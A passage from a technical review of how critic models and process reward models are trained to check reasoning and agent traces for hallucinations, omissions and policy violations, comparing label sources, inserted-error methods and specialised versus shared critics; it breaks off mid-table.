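Rules such as "be courteous" can't be checked as a condition on a tool call, but a strong model can at least try to judge whether a trace follows them. It also only has to read the trace, whereas labelling by continuation requires a model to finish the trace many times. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct beat continuation labels on the same solutions.

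However, the critic also learns to miss the errors that the annotator overlooks. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the critic trained on those labels accepted 95.4% of sound solutions but located the error in only 22.3% of flawed ones. Newer annotators are better, though not yet reliable. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) gave several models 100 synthetic logic traces of 7 to 10 steps. GPT-4o found the first invalid step in 16% of them, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%, though all three models have since been superseded.

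Combining label sources helps in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the strong model and the continuations gave the same location for the first error. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a critic trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the strong model's labels. A larger filtered set of 1.5 million examples produced a 7-billion-parameter critic with an F1 of 73.5%, compared with 61.2% for the 72-billion-parameter strong model used as a judge. The same filter would do harm in policy compliance. When a run succeeds despite a violation, the strong model would label the violating step as an error, while the continuations would label it as correct. The filter would therefore discard exactly the examples the critic needs.

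A critic that writes out its objections needs examples of reasoning to imitate, as well as verdicts. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces*, note that experts' step-by-step compliance reasoning is costly to document, so they generate it instead and call the results policy reasoning traces. These traces contain an assessor's reasoning about a case and are not the traces under review. Adding them to prompts or training data improved models' assessments under HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and the EU's GDPR, and made the models better at citing the right clause.

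Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, give a fuller account of how to produce them. Their critic checks users' messages, not reasoning traces, but the same procedure could label traces:

1. Take each category in public safety datasets and expand it into several policy descriptions with different wording and scope.
2. Pair each message with some policies from its own category and some from others.
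3. Have one model write down what the message asks for, what the policy covers and whether the message complies, followed by a verdict, and have another model evaluate the result.
4. Have three models judge each pair, and use their rate of agreement to estimate how hard it is.
5. Remove examples until violations and hard cases appear in the intended proportions.

Human annotators then checked the quality of the verdicts and the reasoning. On categories the team had kept out of training, the finished critic's F1 was 88.2% when it wrote out its reasoning and 86.6% when it gave only verdicts. That is a fairly small gain, given that writing out the reasoning took over four times as long on average across the tests.

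Generated reasoning is riskier when the model is given the verdict first. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026), a paper on how models should treat instructions hidden in documents, includes a prompt that supplies the correct answer and asks for reasoning that supports it exactly, with no hedging or alternatives. If the supplied answer is wrong, the model will defend it. Given the refund trace and the label "compliant", it could write that a 4-hour delay exceeds the 3-hour limit, and a critic trained on that reasoning would learn to excuse the error.

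### Inserting one error at a time

Some labels come from deliberately inserted errors, since whoever inserts an error knows where it is and what kind it is. OpenAI's contractors inserted errors by hand for CriticGPT. FG-PRM, a set of critics for separate types of hallucination, was also trained on inserted errors.

The procedure starts from a sound trace. In the refund case, the agent would confirm the customer's identity (step 1), state that the record shows a delay of 2 hours 10 minutes (step 2), cite the 3-hour rule (step 3), decline the refund (step 4), move the connecting flight (step 5) and close the case (step 6). One change then produces a version for each aspect:

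| Aspect | Change to the sound trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Step 2 gives the delay as 2 h 40 min | Step 2 contradicts the flight record |
| Policy compliance | Step 4 issues the refund | Step 4 breaks the 3-hour rule |
| Coverage | Step 5 is gone | The request to move the connecting flight is unmet, with the gap just before the case closes |

The false delay is 2 hours 40 minutes because a 4-hour delay would make the refund look due. Step 4 would then either grant the refund, which adds a policy violation, or decline it, which makes the trace contradict itself. At 2 hours 40 minutes, declining the refund is still right, so only one aspect changes.

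Whoever deletes step 5 also has to renumber the later steps and remove any later mention of the new flight. Otherwise, the critic could detect the deletion from the gap in the numbering or from those mentions.

The policy version needs a counterpart in which the refund is permitted, for the reason Yu found. If the flight record showed a delay of 3 hours 20 minutes and the agent reported it correctly, the refund would be proper and the developer would label the trace compliant.

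### When a critic learns the style of the insertion

If one model writes false steps into another model's trace, those steps may be longer, blander or more confidently worded than the rest. A critic can learn to detect those differences without checking whether the steps are correct. It would then do very well on test errors made in the same way but miss the errors that agents make on their own.

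One way to prevent this is to change the evidence but not the trace. The version with a delay of 2 hours 40 minutes is a hallucination when paired with the original record but sound when paired with one that shows 2 hours 40 minutes. If both pairs are in the training data, the critic can only tell them apart by reading the record. Developers can also have the same model reword some sound steps without changing their meaning, so that rewording no longer predicts an error.

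Inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. The DeepSeek-R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested usually recovered after an inserted error. In ordinary GSM8K runs, however, their figures imply that only 7% to 11% of traces that reached a wrong conclusion still led to a right answer. A model can often detect an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6, but its own mistakes are ones it failed to avoid. A critic therefore needs testing on natural errors even if its training data has no stylistic clues.

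Phan and colleagues also faced the style problem. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and it separated runs with an inserted error from ordinary runs almost perfectly, but it might only have been detecting that corrupted text looks different. So they compared runs that recovered from the inserted error with runs that did not. The activations still differed, even though both groups contained corrupted text. The same approach works for critics, using traces that have had the same editing but deserve different labels.

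### Labels from provers and planners

In formal logic, a program can confirm that an inserted error is actually wrong. Chi and Wang call their version verifiable counterfactual supervision. They build a correct chain of reasoning in symbols, with a theorem prover checking every step, and then corrupt one step, for example by altering its conclusion or applying a rule backwards. If the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, they discard the example. The prover recomputes everything after the error so that the rest of the chain is consistent with it. They then translate both chains into English with the same background, names and wording for each relation, which limits stylistic clues to which chain is corrupted.

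Training on this data raised Llama-3.1-8B's average ProcessBench F1 from 4.1% to 10.0% with 5,000 examples and to 19.2% with 20,000. The training set contained no mathematics, so some skill seems to have transferred, although part of the gain may come from learning the task. Even the higher score is far below the 56.5% of the critic trained on human labels, which started from a model specialised in mathematics. On logic problems, where the critic chose the best of eight answers, the Qwen version averaged 0.615, barely ahead of the 0.610 of a model adapted to mathematics.

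Recomputing the later steps suits a critic that looks for the first error, but it can mix aspects, as the false 4-hour delay would in the refund trace.

Pisano and Navigli get their labels from planning problems, in which an agent must reach a goal through a series of permitted actions, such as moving crates around a warehouse. At each point they sample various actions, and a planning program works out what each would lead to:

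- 0: the action is impossible because its preconditions do not hold.
- 0.25: the goal can no longer be reached.
- 0.5: the best plan from there has to return to an earlier state.
- 0.75: the action is valid but not part of any optimal plan.
- 1: the action belongs to an optimal plan.

They produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems without using graphics processors. They mixed this data with existing sets because the templates turn actions into rather stilted English. Adding it to Math-Shepherd's continuation labels raised ProcessBench F1 from 30.4% to 44.0%. Adding it to PRM800K raised F1 from 60.6% to 62.9%, but the critic wrongly flagged sound solutions more often on three of the four problem sets. On the science, medicine and logic questions of the MR-Ben benchmark, adding it to PRM800K raised the score from 27.6% to 33.5%. The mixed sets were also much larger, which may explain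 some of these gains.

Of the five categories, the impossible action is the closest to a policy violation. A rule such as "Refund only if the delay is at least 3 hours" is a precondition, and a planner could check it the same way. But broken preconditions and inefficiency are both scored on the same scale from 0 to 1. A developer who wants a separate policy critic would do better to keep the category as the label, so that an inefficient but permitted route doesn't count as a partial violation.

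## Does training one critic per aspect find more errors?

Separate critics for each aspect have beaten general ones in several studies, but they also had more labels, more parameters or both, so the separation may explain little of the gains. Fine-Grained RLHF, an early example from 2023, used models that are now outdated and scored long answers rather than reasoning traces, but FG-PRM later applied much the same design to traces.

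### Three critics for long answers

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the answering model trains on the reward model's scores. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong or in what way.

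They replaced the reward model with three critics. Annotators read answers to ambiguous factual questions, which the small model T5-large had written from supplied passages, and marked each error with its type. The team then trained one critic per type on about 2,800 annotated examples:

| Critic | What it looks for | When it gives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | After each part of a sentence |
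| Factuality | Claims that are wrong or that the passages don't support | After each sentence |
| Completeness | Missing information | Once, at the end |

The relevance and factuality critics return +1 for a sound segment and −1 for a flawed one. The completeness critic returns a number that is higher when less is missing. The answering model's reward at position t in its text is then

rₜ = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(t) − penalty

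Rₖ(t) is critic k's score for the segment that ends at t, or 0 if none ends there. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

Annotators compared the three-critic model's answers to 200 questions with those of a model trained on ordinary preferences. They rated the three-critic model's answer better on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The evidence is stronger for completeness alone, where the three-critic model won 39 comparisons and lost 19, a gap that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

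These figures describe the answers, so they don't show how many errors the critics found. Wu and colleagues also tested the critics separately. The relevance critic classified 69.6% of segments correctly, and the factuality critic 77.8% of sentences. The completeness critic picked the more complete of two answers in 70.9% of pairs, while the general reward model picked the preferred answer in only 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. But the completeness critic and the general reward model predicted different labels. Annotators agreed more about specific errors than about overall preference, so completeness may be easier to predict. A direct test would have the general reward model pick the more complete answer from the same pairs.

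The three critics also give scores more often than the general one, which helps by itself. In a separate experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues kept the aspect and the scoring program the same and changed only the frequency. Training with one score per text reduced GPT-2's toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training with one score per sentence reduced it to 0.081. Some of the improvement in the long answers could therefore come from more frequent scores rather than from separate aspects.

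There is better evidence that the three critics measure different things. When the team trained the model without the relevance critic, its answers became about three-quarters longer because it copied long stretches of the passages, and its completeness score rose from 0.266 to 0.742. Without the factuality critic, the model tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and make things up.

### Six critics for six kinds of hallucination

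Li, Luo and Du (2025), in *FG-PRM*, applied the idea to reasoning traces, in this case step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The work first circulated in 2024. They use "hallucination" broadly and train a separate PRM for each of six types:

- Context inconsistency: the step misquotes the question.
- Logical inconsistency: the step contradicts an earlier step.
- Instruction inconsistency: the step ignores an instruction, for example by giving a decimal where the question asks for a fraction.
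- Calculation error: the step gets a sum wrong.
- Factual inconsistency: the step contradicts a known fact, such as the length of a mile.
- Fabrication: the step relies on something nobody can verify, such as a theorem that doesn't exist.

Only three of FG-PRM's six error types (context inconsistency, factual inconsistency and fabrication) are clearly hallucinations in the narrow sense used for the refund trace. Ignoring an instruction is closer to a policy violation, and none of the six types is meant for omissions. The FG-PRM results are therefore evidence on whether it helps to separate error types in mathematics, which is quite different from separating hallucination, coverage and policy compliance.

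The training data comes from inserted errors:

1. Take a correct worked solution from GSM8K or MATH.
2. For each step and each type, have Llama3-70B decide from written rules whether the step could contain that error. A step without any arithmetic can't contain a calculation error.
3. If it could, give the same model the question, the correct steps so far, instructions for that type and two examples, and have it write a false next step.
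4. Train one PRM per type to decide, for every step, whether that type of error is present.

Seven hundred solutions from each problem set yielded 12,000 examples. The correct steps come from reference solutions and the false ones from Llama3-70B, so a critic could partly learn to recognise Llama's style.

To score a whole solution, Li, Luo and Du add up the verdicts of all six critics on all L steps:

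R(x, y) = Σₜ Σᵢ rₜ(x, yᵢ), with t from 1 to 6 and i from 1 to L

The sign of a critic's score is easy to get wrong because detection and reward use opposite conventions. In detection, a positive label means that the error is present. In the reward, rₜ is +1 when critic t finds no error of its type in step i and −1 when it finds one, so a high total indicates a clean solution. Someone who added up the probabilities of hallucination, or their logarithms, and picked the highest total would choose the worst candidate. The paper's own worked example mixes the two conventions. It describes a faulty step as having a high logical-inconsistency score, but the printed score is 0.07, and the low value indicates the error.

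The formula, taken literally, also favours long solutions. If the critics raise F flags in total on a solution with L steps, the sum is 6L − 2F. A flawless five-step solution scores 30, while a ten-step solution with one error that all six critics flag scores 48.

### What the six critics caught

Li, Luo and Du tested the critics on generated errors of each type. The table shows recall, then precision, in per cent, for a general PRM, the six separate critics and GPT-3.5 Turbo as a prompted judge.

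| Error type | General PRM | FG-PRM | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 41.5 / 39.3 | 57.1 / 42.8 | 44.0 / 40.3 |
| Logical inconsistency | 49.8 / 42.1 | 59.7 / 51.3 | 60.0 / 48.8 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 49.3 / 44.3 | 56.0 / 52.8 | 46.0 / 45.0 |
| Calculation error | 54.1 / 32.4 | 54.6 / 41.3 | 54.1 / 42.4 |
| Factual inconsistency | 35.2 / 37.4 | 46.2 / 40.3 | 47.7 / 41.2 |
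| Fabrication | 61.5 / 52.7 | 63.5 / 58.9 | 92.0 / 89.0 |
| Average | 48.6 / 41.4 | 56.2 / 47.9 | 57.3 / 51.1 |

The separate critics beat the general PRM on both measures for every error type, which is the best evidence here for specialisation. A lower threshold can't explain most of the improvement, because for four of the six types the separate critics raised fewer false alarms per 100 real errors, as calculated from recall and precision. For every 100 logical inconsistencies, for example, they found 60 and raised 57 false alarms, while the general PRM found 50 and raised 69. For the other two types, context and factual inconsistencies, recall rose by 16 and 11 points, but false alarms rose too.

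Recall of calculation errors hardly changed. These are among the most common errors in mathematics, and a general critic has to learn to find them anyway, so a specialist has less to add.

A general PRM doesn't label errors by type, so the comparison also depends on how its flags are matched to error types. It may get credit for finding an error even if it flagged the step for the wrong reason.

On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better than the six trained critics, although it had no training for the task. Its lead comes entirely from fabrication, where it found 92% of the errors. Li, Luo and Du attribute this to its size and wider knowledge of facts. If a theorem was not in a small critic's training data, the critic has no way to tell whether someone made it up. Without fabrication, the critics' average recall would be 54.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 50.4%.

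Generated errors may not be representative, so three graduate students also labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's solutions to 50 MATH problems. FG-PRM's average F1 was 48.4% on these, close to its 49.9% on generated errors. The critics therefore seem to have learned more than Llama's style. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53.1%. Both systems scored low, and a reviewer who relied on either would miss many errors and investigate many false alarms.

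In the worked example, a problem about the surface area of a box, one step gives 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70. FG-PRM missed this error and gave the step 0.87, a score that marks it as sound. It did detect a logical inconsistency in the next step, which the general PRM passed with a score of 0.80.

### Choosing answers with the six critics

Li, Luo and Du also had the critics choose the best of 64 solutions written by Llama3-70B. With critics built on Llama-3-8B, these were the shares of problems where the chosen answer was right:

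| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 88% | 48% |
| General PRM, trained on the original 700 solutions | 90% | 53% |
| General PRM, trained on 12,000 Math-Shepherd examples | 91% | 53% |
| FG-PRM, trained on 12,000 generated examples | 93% | 58% |

Each test set had 100 problems, so the five-point lead on MATH is five problems. The Math-Shepherd row is a useful comparison because it has the same number of training examples, but its labels come from continuations instead of inserted errors. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on labels from different sources and found that the source made a large difference. A general PRM with a different base model, trained on 400,000 Math-Shepherd examples, reached 56% on MATH.

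Removing one critic at a time lowered accuracy on MATH by 2 to 5 points. The six drops add up to 19 points, but the whole set is only 10 points better than taking the most common answer, so the drops don't measure each critic's separate contribution. Without the calculation critic, the other five did no better than one general PRM.

Li, Luo and Du did not compare FG-PRM with a general PRM trained on the same 12,000 generated examples with the error types removed, so we can't tell whether FG-PRM gained from having separate critics or from better training data. They did train a single model with seven outputs on the same data. It did worse than the six critics, though it tended to predict "no error" because most steps had none.

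Later researchers have questioned the need for separate models. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, by Pala, Sharma and colleagues, keeps the error types but uses one model, PathFinder-PRM, which first classifies mathematical and consistency errors in a step and then uses the results to judge whether the step is correct. *PRMBench* tested critics more thoroughly, using 83,456 step labels to measure how well 25 models detect particular kinds of error, and found significant weaknesses in the current PRMs among them. The prompted models in the FG-PRM study are long out of date, so we can learn little from its figures about how a specialised critic compares with a good judge today.

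### Six adapters and paired examples

In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) compared specialised critics with newer judges. They trained six small critics on Qwen3-8B, one for each yes-or-no criterion. Each critic is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained without changing the base model. The critics score answers and, for one criterion, tool calls, but not reasoning traces.

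The method, called CPA, deals with a weakness of ordinary labels. Suppose one answer in the training set contains a hallucination and another doesn't. They probably answer different questions, in different styles and at different lengths, so the critic can't tell which difference decides the label. CPA gives it a closer comparison:

1. Start with a labelled answer to a question.
2. Have DeepSeek-V3.2 write another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label.
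3. Have DeepSeek-R1 compare the two answers, once in each order. Keep the pair only if its verdict fits the labels both times, and otherwise try again.
4. Train the critic on the original answers and on the pairs, with a written reason before each verdict.

In the refund case, one answer in the pair would give the delay as 4 hours and the other as 2 hours 10 minutes. The critic is trained on such pairs, but in use it judges one answer at a time.

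The main measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 for answers that meet the criterion and the F1 for answers that don't. All figures are percentages.

| Criterion | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Adapter, single answers only | Adapter, CPA | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 68.7 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 |
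| No hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 | 91.0 |
| Tool parameters taken from the context | 71.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 78.6 |

The CPA critics averaged 90.4, which is 11.8 points above Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three commercial or open models prompted as judges. Most of the improvement came from training Qwen3-8B on the criterion with ordinary labels, which raised its score from 74.5 to 87.9. The pairs added another 2.5 points.

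The critics' lead over the judges depends partly on one odd criterion, whether an answer "reads as human-written". The team labelled each answer by a majority vote of five frontier models, so the label shows how those models classified the answer, not who wrote it. GPT 5.6 scored 35.9 on this criterion. Without it, GPT 5.6 becomes the best of the three judges and the critics' lead shrinks to 9.5 points. The judges had no examples to learn from and ran only once.

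Prompted judges did score highest on tool parameters, with GPT 5.6 at 91.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 92.0. This criterion covers whether each value in a tool call comes from the user or from earlier results, so of the six criteria it is the closest to checking the airline agent's actions against the record.

### Why pairs might help

Zangooei and colleagues explain the gain by how strongly each kind of training example constrains the critic. Consider a single parameter θ. Near its best value for single answers, θ₁, the loss is roughly a parabola with curvature h₁. For pairs, the best value is θ₂ and the curvature is h₂. If a share w of the training examples are single answers, training on both kinds together leads to

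θ = ( w h₁θ₁ + (1 − w) h₂θ₂ ) / ( w h₁ + (1 − w) h₂ )

High curvature means that the loss rises quickly as the parameter moves away from its best value. If the parameter doesn't affect the loss on the pairs, h₂ is zero and θ stays at θ₁. One could instead train two adapters separately and average their weights, but that moves every parameter the same fraction of the way towards θ₂. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, an equal merge gives 2 even when the pairs contain no information about the parameter.

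Because the two answers in a pair should differ only on the criterion, the pairs ought to constrain only the parameters that decide it. Training on pairs and single answers together should then beat merging, and it did on all six criteria at every weight the team tried. The best merged adapters averaged 86.6, below the 87.9 from training on single answers alone. These results match the explanation's prediction, but the team did not measure the curvatures.

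Another, simpler explanation is that CPA roughly doubles the training set. The hallucination critic, for example, had 1,538 examples instead of 792, and with the same number of passes through the data, it also had about twice as much training. The new answers also contain knowledge from DeepSeek's much larger models. Each new answer has a label, so the team could have tested whether the pairing matters, or only the extra material, by adding them as ordinary single answers.

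There is also reason for some caution about the highest scores. For correctness, each TruthfulQA question has a right and a wrong answer, and the team split the data between training and testing by answer rather than by question. A critic may have seen the right answer to a question in training before judging the wrong one in the test. CPA could make this worse, because the wrong answer that DeepSeek-V3.2 writes for training may resemble the one in the test. The team also trained each critic from only one random seed, so the reported spread over ten runs doesn't include variation between training runs. On harmful content, the gain from pairs is about as large as the reported spread.

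The study also doesn't test whether training a separate critic for each criterion helps, because no single adapter was trained on all six. The prompt already states the criterion, so one adapter could have been trained on all 13,156 examples and then judged each criterion in turn. If it had also scored 90, the only advantage of six adapters would be that developers could replace one without retraining the others.

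### What a fair comparison holds equal

To find out whether separation itself helps, a study has to give both sides the same resources. Five conditions matter most:

- Base model. A newer or larger model may simply be the better critic.
- Labelled data. Both sides should train on the same traces with errors in the same places. The general critic's labels leave out the types.
- Parameters. Three critics of 8 billion parameters call for about 24 billion on the general side.
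- Number of calls. If six critics each read a trace once, the general critic should also get six readings.
- False-positive rate. Both sides should raise false alarms equally often.

The last condition is easy to overlook when every critic looks accurate by itself. Suppose six critics each wrongly flag 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. The chance that at least one flags a given sound step is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. For the combined rate to stay at 5%, each critic could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of sound steps, and its recall would fall. Real critics tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the combined rate would usually be lower than 26.5%, but a team can't work out from six separate rates how many sound traces its reviewers will have to read.

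None of the three studies meets all five conditions:

| Held equal? | Fine-Grained RLHF, against one reward model | FG-PRM, against a general PRM | CPA adapters, against Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled data | Same labelling time, different labels | No, 12,000 examples against 700 | No, the judge had none |
| Parameters | No, three critics against one | No, six critics against one | No |
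| Number of calls | No, three against one | No, six against one | Yes, one per criterion |
| False-positive rate | Not matched | Not matched, though lower for four types | Not matched |

Fine-Grained RLHF comes closest to a fair comparison on data, since the same annotators did both kinds of labelling and spent about six minutes per question on each. But its critics also differ in how often they give scores, and the toxicity experiment shows that this can produce a gain even when the aspect stays the same. In the FG-PRM study, the main problem is data, because the general PRM in the detection test had about a seventeenth as many examples as the specialised ones. The CPA study compares training with prompting, so its 11.8-point difference isn't evidence that separate critics are better than a general one.

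Even with equal data, six critics could win simply because there are six of them. If each critic's score contains random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two critics have a correlation of ρ, the average of m critics has an error variance of

σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m )

With ρ = 0.5, averaging six critics cuts the variance by about 42%, whether or not they specialise. FG-PRM adds six critics' verdicts together to choose an answer, so it may benefit from this reduction. A control would train six general PRMs from different random seeds, add up their scores in the same way, and test whether the specialists still choose better answers. Averaging is a weaker explanation for the detection results, because each specialist worked alone on its own type of error.

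Specialists could also do worse in a fair test. A general critic learns from every flawed step in the training set, whereas a specialist's only positive examples are errors of its own type, which would be a sixth of the total if there were six equally common types. If the types have much in common, the general critic makes better use of the same labels.

The strongest reason to expect a gain is that each specialist can read different material. Wu and colleagues gave the passages to the factuality critic but not to the relevance critic, which didn't need them. In the refund case, each specialist would get only the material its aspect needs. A general critic would have to read everything and work out what to check each step against. To isolate this effect, an experiment could give the specialists and the general critic all the material in one run and only the relevant part in another, then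 compare the specialists' advantage in the two runs.

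## Can one model with several outputs do the same job?

A team that wants separate scores for hallucination, coverage and policy compliance can train one language model with a small output layer for each aspect, instead of training three critics. In the most direct comparison so far, on mathematics, one model with two outputs did slightly better than two separate models. In the FG-PRM study, however, a single model with seven outputs did worse than six separate critics. Neither study tested coverage or policy compliance.

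### How the outputs share a model

As a language model reads a trace, it turns the text up to each point into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Each output layer k has its own weights wₖ and bias bₖ, and computes

rₖ = σ( wₖ · h + bₖ )

The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. These layers are tiny compared with the model. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion parameters, and its hidden state has 2,880 numbers, so an output layer for one aspect needs 2,881 parameters.

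Training adds the losses together:

L = L(hallucination) + L(coverage) + L(policy)

If a trace has no label for one aspect, the developer leaves that aspect's term out of the loss. The terms can also apply at different points, with the hallucination term at every step and the coverage term only at the end, when an omission becomes certain.

Each output layer learns only from its own loss, but the model underneath learns from all three. This helps when the aspects depend on the same information. In the refund trace, every score depends on what the customer asked for and what the agent did in response. A team with 10,000 traces labelled for hallucination and 500 labelled for policy might therefore get more accurate policy scores from a shared model than from one trained on the 500 alone.

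Sharing can also do harm. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise it fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Adding two losses means adding their gradients, g₁ and g₂. With a small step size η, one update changes the first loss by roughly

ΔL₁ ≈ −η ( ‖g₁‖² + g₁ · g₂ )

When g₁ · g₂ is negative, the two aspects push the shared parameters in conflicting directions. Suppose the policy gradient has length 1, the hallucination gradient has length 4, and g₁ · g₂ is −2. The update lowers the hallucination loss by about 14η but raises the policy loss by about η. This is more likely to happen to a rare aspect, because few examples contribute to its gradient. Developers can give a rare aspect's loss a larger weight, but they have to find one that doesn't damage the other outputs.

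Rare errors cause a second problem, since an output can reach a low loss by always predicting "no error", as FG-PRM's seven-output model tended to do. Separate critics can fail in the same way, but a developer can rebalance the training data for one critic without changing it for the others.

### Labelling the error before scoring the step

PathFinder-PRM has two error labels and a score, but they all come from the model's ordinary next-word output and not from added layers. Pala and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and it reads each step of a mathematics solution twice:

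1. In the first pass, the model fills in two blanks at once, one for mathematical errors and one for consistency errors. Mathematical errors include bad arithmetic, misapplied formulas and invalid inferences. Consistency errors are conflicts with the question, an earlier step or an established constraint.
2. In the second pass, the model reads the same text with both labels filled in, and the probability it gives to "correct" is the step's score.

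A step that gives 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 should get a bad mathematical label and a good consistency label, and the second pass should then give it a low score. The model predicts both labels at the same time so that the first can't influence the second. However, it passes on only the more likely option for each label, so the second pass gets the same input whether the first pass gave that option a probability of 51% or 99%.

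The training set has about 400,000 examples. Some 345,000 come from PRM800K, and Pala and colleagues converted its human marks as follows:

| Human mark | Mathematical label | Consistency label | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Sound | Sound | Correct |
| Neutral | Sound | Sound | Not correct, because the step doesn't help |
| Bad | A model decides | A model decides | A model decides |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B labelled the bad steps, and the team discarded any that it labelled sound on all three counts. The other 55,000 examples are a Mistral model's solutions, whose steps already had continuation labels. The DeepSeek model labelled these too, and the team kept only labels that fitted the continuation results. Both filters check whether a step has an error but not what type of error it is, so an example stays in even if the model labels an arithmetic slip as a consistency error.

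PathFinder-PRM reached an average F1 of 65.2% on ProcessBench when trained only on the PRM800K examples. Pala and colleagues give 58.5% for the critic that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K, although the four scores they list for it average 56.5%. Adding the Mistral examples raised PathFinder-PRM's score to 69.5%, still below the 73.5% of Zhang and colleagues' larger critic, which was trained on 1.5 million examples. On PRMBench, which tests for particular kinds of error, PathFinder-PRM scored 67.7 and that larger critic scored 65.5. A prompted Gemini 2.0 model, now long out of date, scored 68.8.

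The error labels explain little of the lead over the first of those critics. When Pala and colleagues trained the same model on the same PRM800K data without them, it still scored 64.9%, so the labels added 0.3 points. They made more difference on the full dataset, where the team also tried a version that keeps both passes but merges the two error types into one "any error" label:

| Version | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | Guided search |
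|---|---|---|---|
| Two error labels, then the score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| One "any error" label, then the score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Score only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

Results on the two benchmarks suggest different reasons why the full version performs best. On ProcessBench, a single "any error" label was slightly worse than no label at all, so the benefit seems to come from separating the error types. On PRMBench, the single label gave most of the gain, and separating the types added only 0.4 points.

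On PRMBench, the model's score on contradictions between steps rose from 62.6 to 68.7 with the error labels, but its score on redundant steps fell from 57.9 to 52.1. A redundant step contains neither type of error, so the first pass marks it as free of both, and the second pass may rely too heavily on those labels. A model could likewise overlook a forgotten request if its first pass labelled only hallucinations and policy violations.

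In guided search, another model proposed eight possible next steps at a time, and the critic chose which to keep. The last column of the table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over six test sets. The 2.8-point advantage over the score-only version comes almost entirely from solving three extra problems on each of two small competition sets, AIME24 and AMC23.

Pala and colleagues also report that PathFinder-PRM beat Zhang and colleagues' larger critic in this search, by 48.3 to 46.8. That lead depends on one test set, College MATH, without which the larger critic leads by 48.3 to 46.9. Every version of PathFinder-PRM solved 53.5% to 55.0% of the College MATH problems, while the rival critics, whose results come from an earlier paper, all solved 35.5% to 41.0%. A gap this wide and uniform suggests that the two teams ran or marked the test differently.

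Pala and colleagues showed that error labels can improve a general score, but they didn't train a separate critic for each error type, so their results don't show whether a shared model can replace specialists.

### Two outputs against two separate models

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, did compare a shared model with separate ones. Their critic, also called DuaShepherd, has one output layer for the correctness of the steps so far and one for "potential", the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. They built it in three stages, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B each time:

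1. Train one critic for correctness on PRM800K's human labels and another for potential on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels.
2. Have both critics score every step of the Math-Shepherd solutions.
3. Train a new model with two outputs to reproduce both sets of scores.

DuaShepherd's final score is the two outputs multiplied together. Suppose it has to choose among three half-finished solutions:

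| Solution so far | Correctness | Potential | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mistakes, but heading for a dead end | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| B: a mistake that the solver will probably fix | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| C: probably sound and fairly promising | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

Correctness alone would pick A and potential alone would pick B, but the product picks C.

Wu and colleagues justify the multiplication by the chain rule of probability, but the chain rule requires the probability of success given that the steps are correct, and the second output estimates the overall probability of success. If the steps are correct with probability 0.7, and the solver succeeds 90% of the time after correct steps and 30% of the time after flawed ones, the overall probability of success is 0.72. The product is then 0.50, while the true probability that the steps are correct and the solver succeeds is 0.63.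 The product can still rank solutions well, even though it is not a correct estimate of that probability.

The product is also stricter than either output alone. On ProcessBench, Wu and colleagues flagged any step that scored below 0.5, a rule that would flag solution C even though it passes on each output. Multiplying the scores of the two separate critics raised F1 from 57.5%, for the correctness critic alone, to 63.0%. Some of that gain may come just from flagging more steps. Adjusting the correctness critic's threshold to flag more steps, without the second critic, would have tested this.

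The comparison between separate and shared models doesn't have that problem, because each row below treats both the same way. The MATH500 rows give the share of 500 problems solved when the critic picks the best of 64 solutions.

| Test | Score used | Two separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | Correctness | 57.5 | 59.0 |
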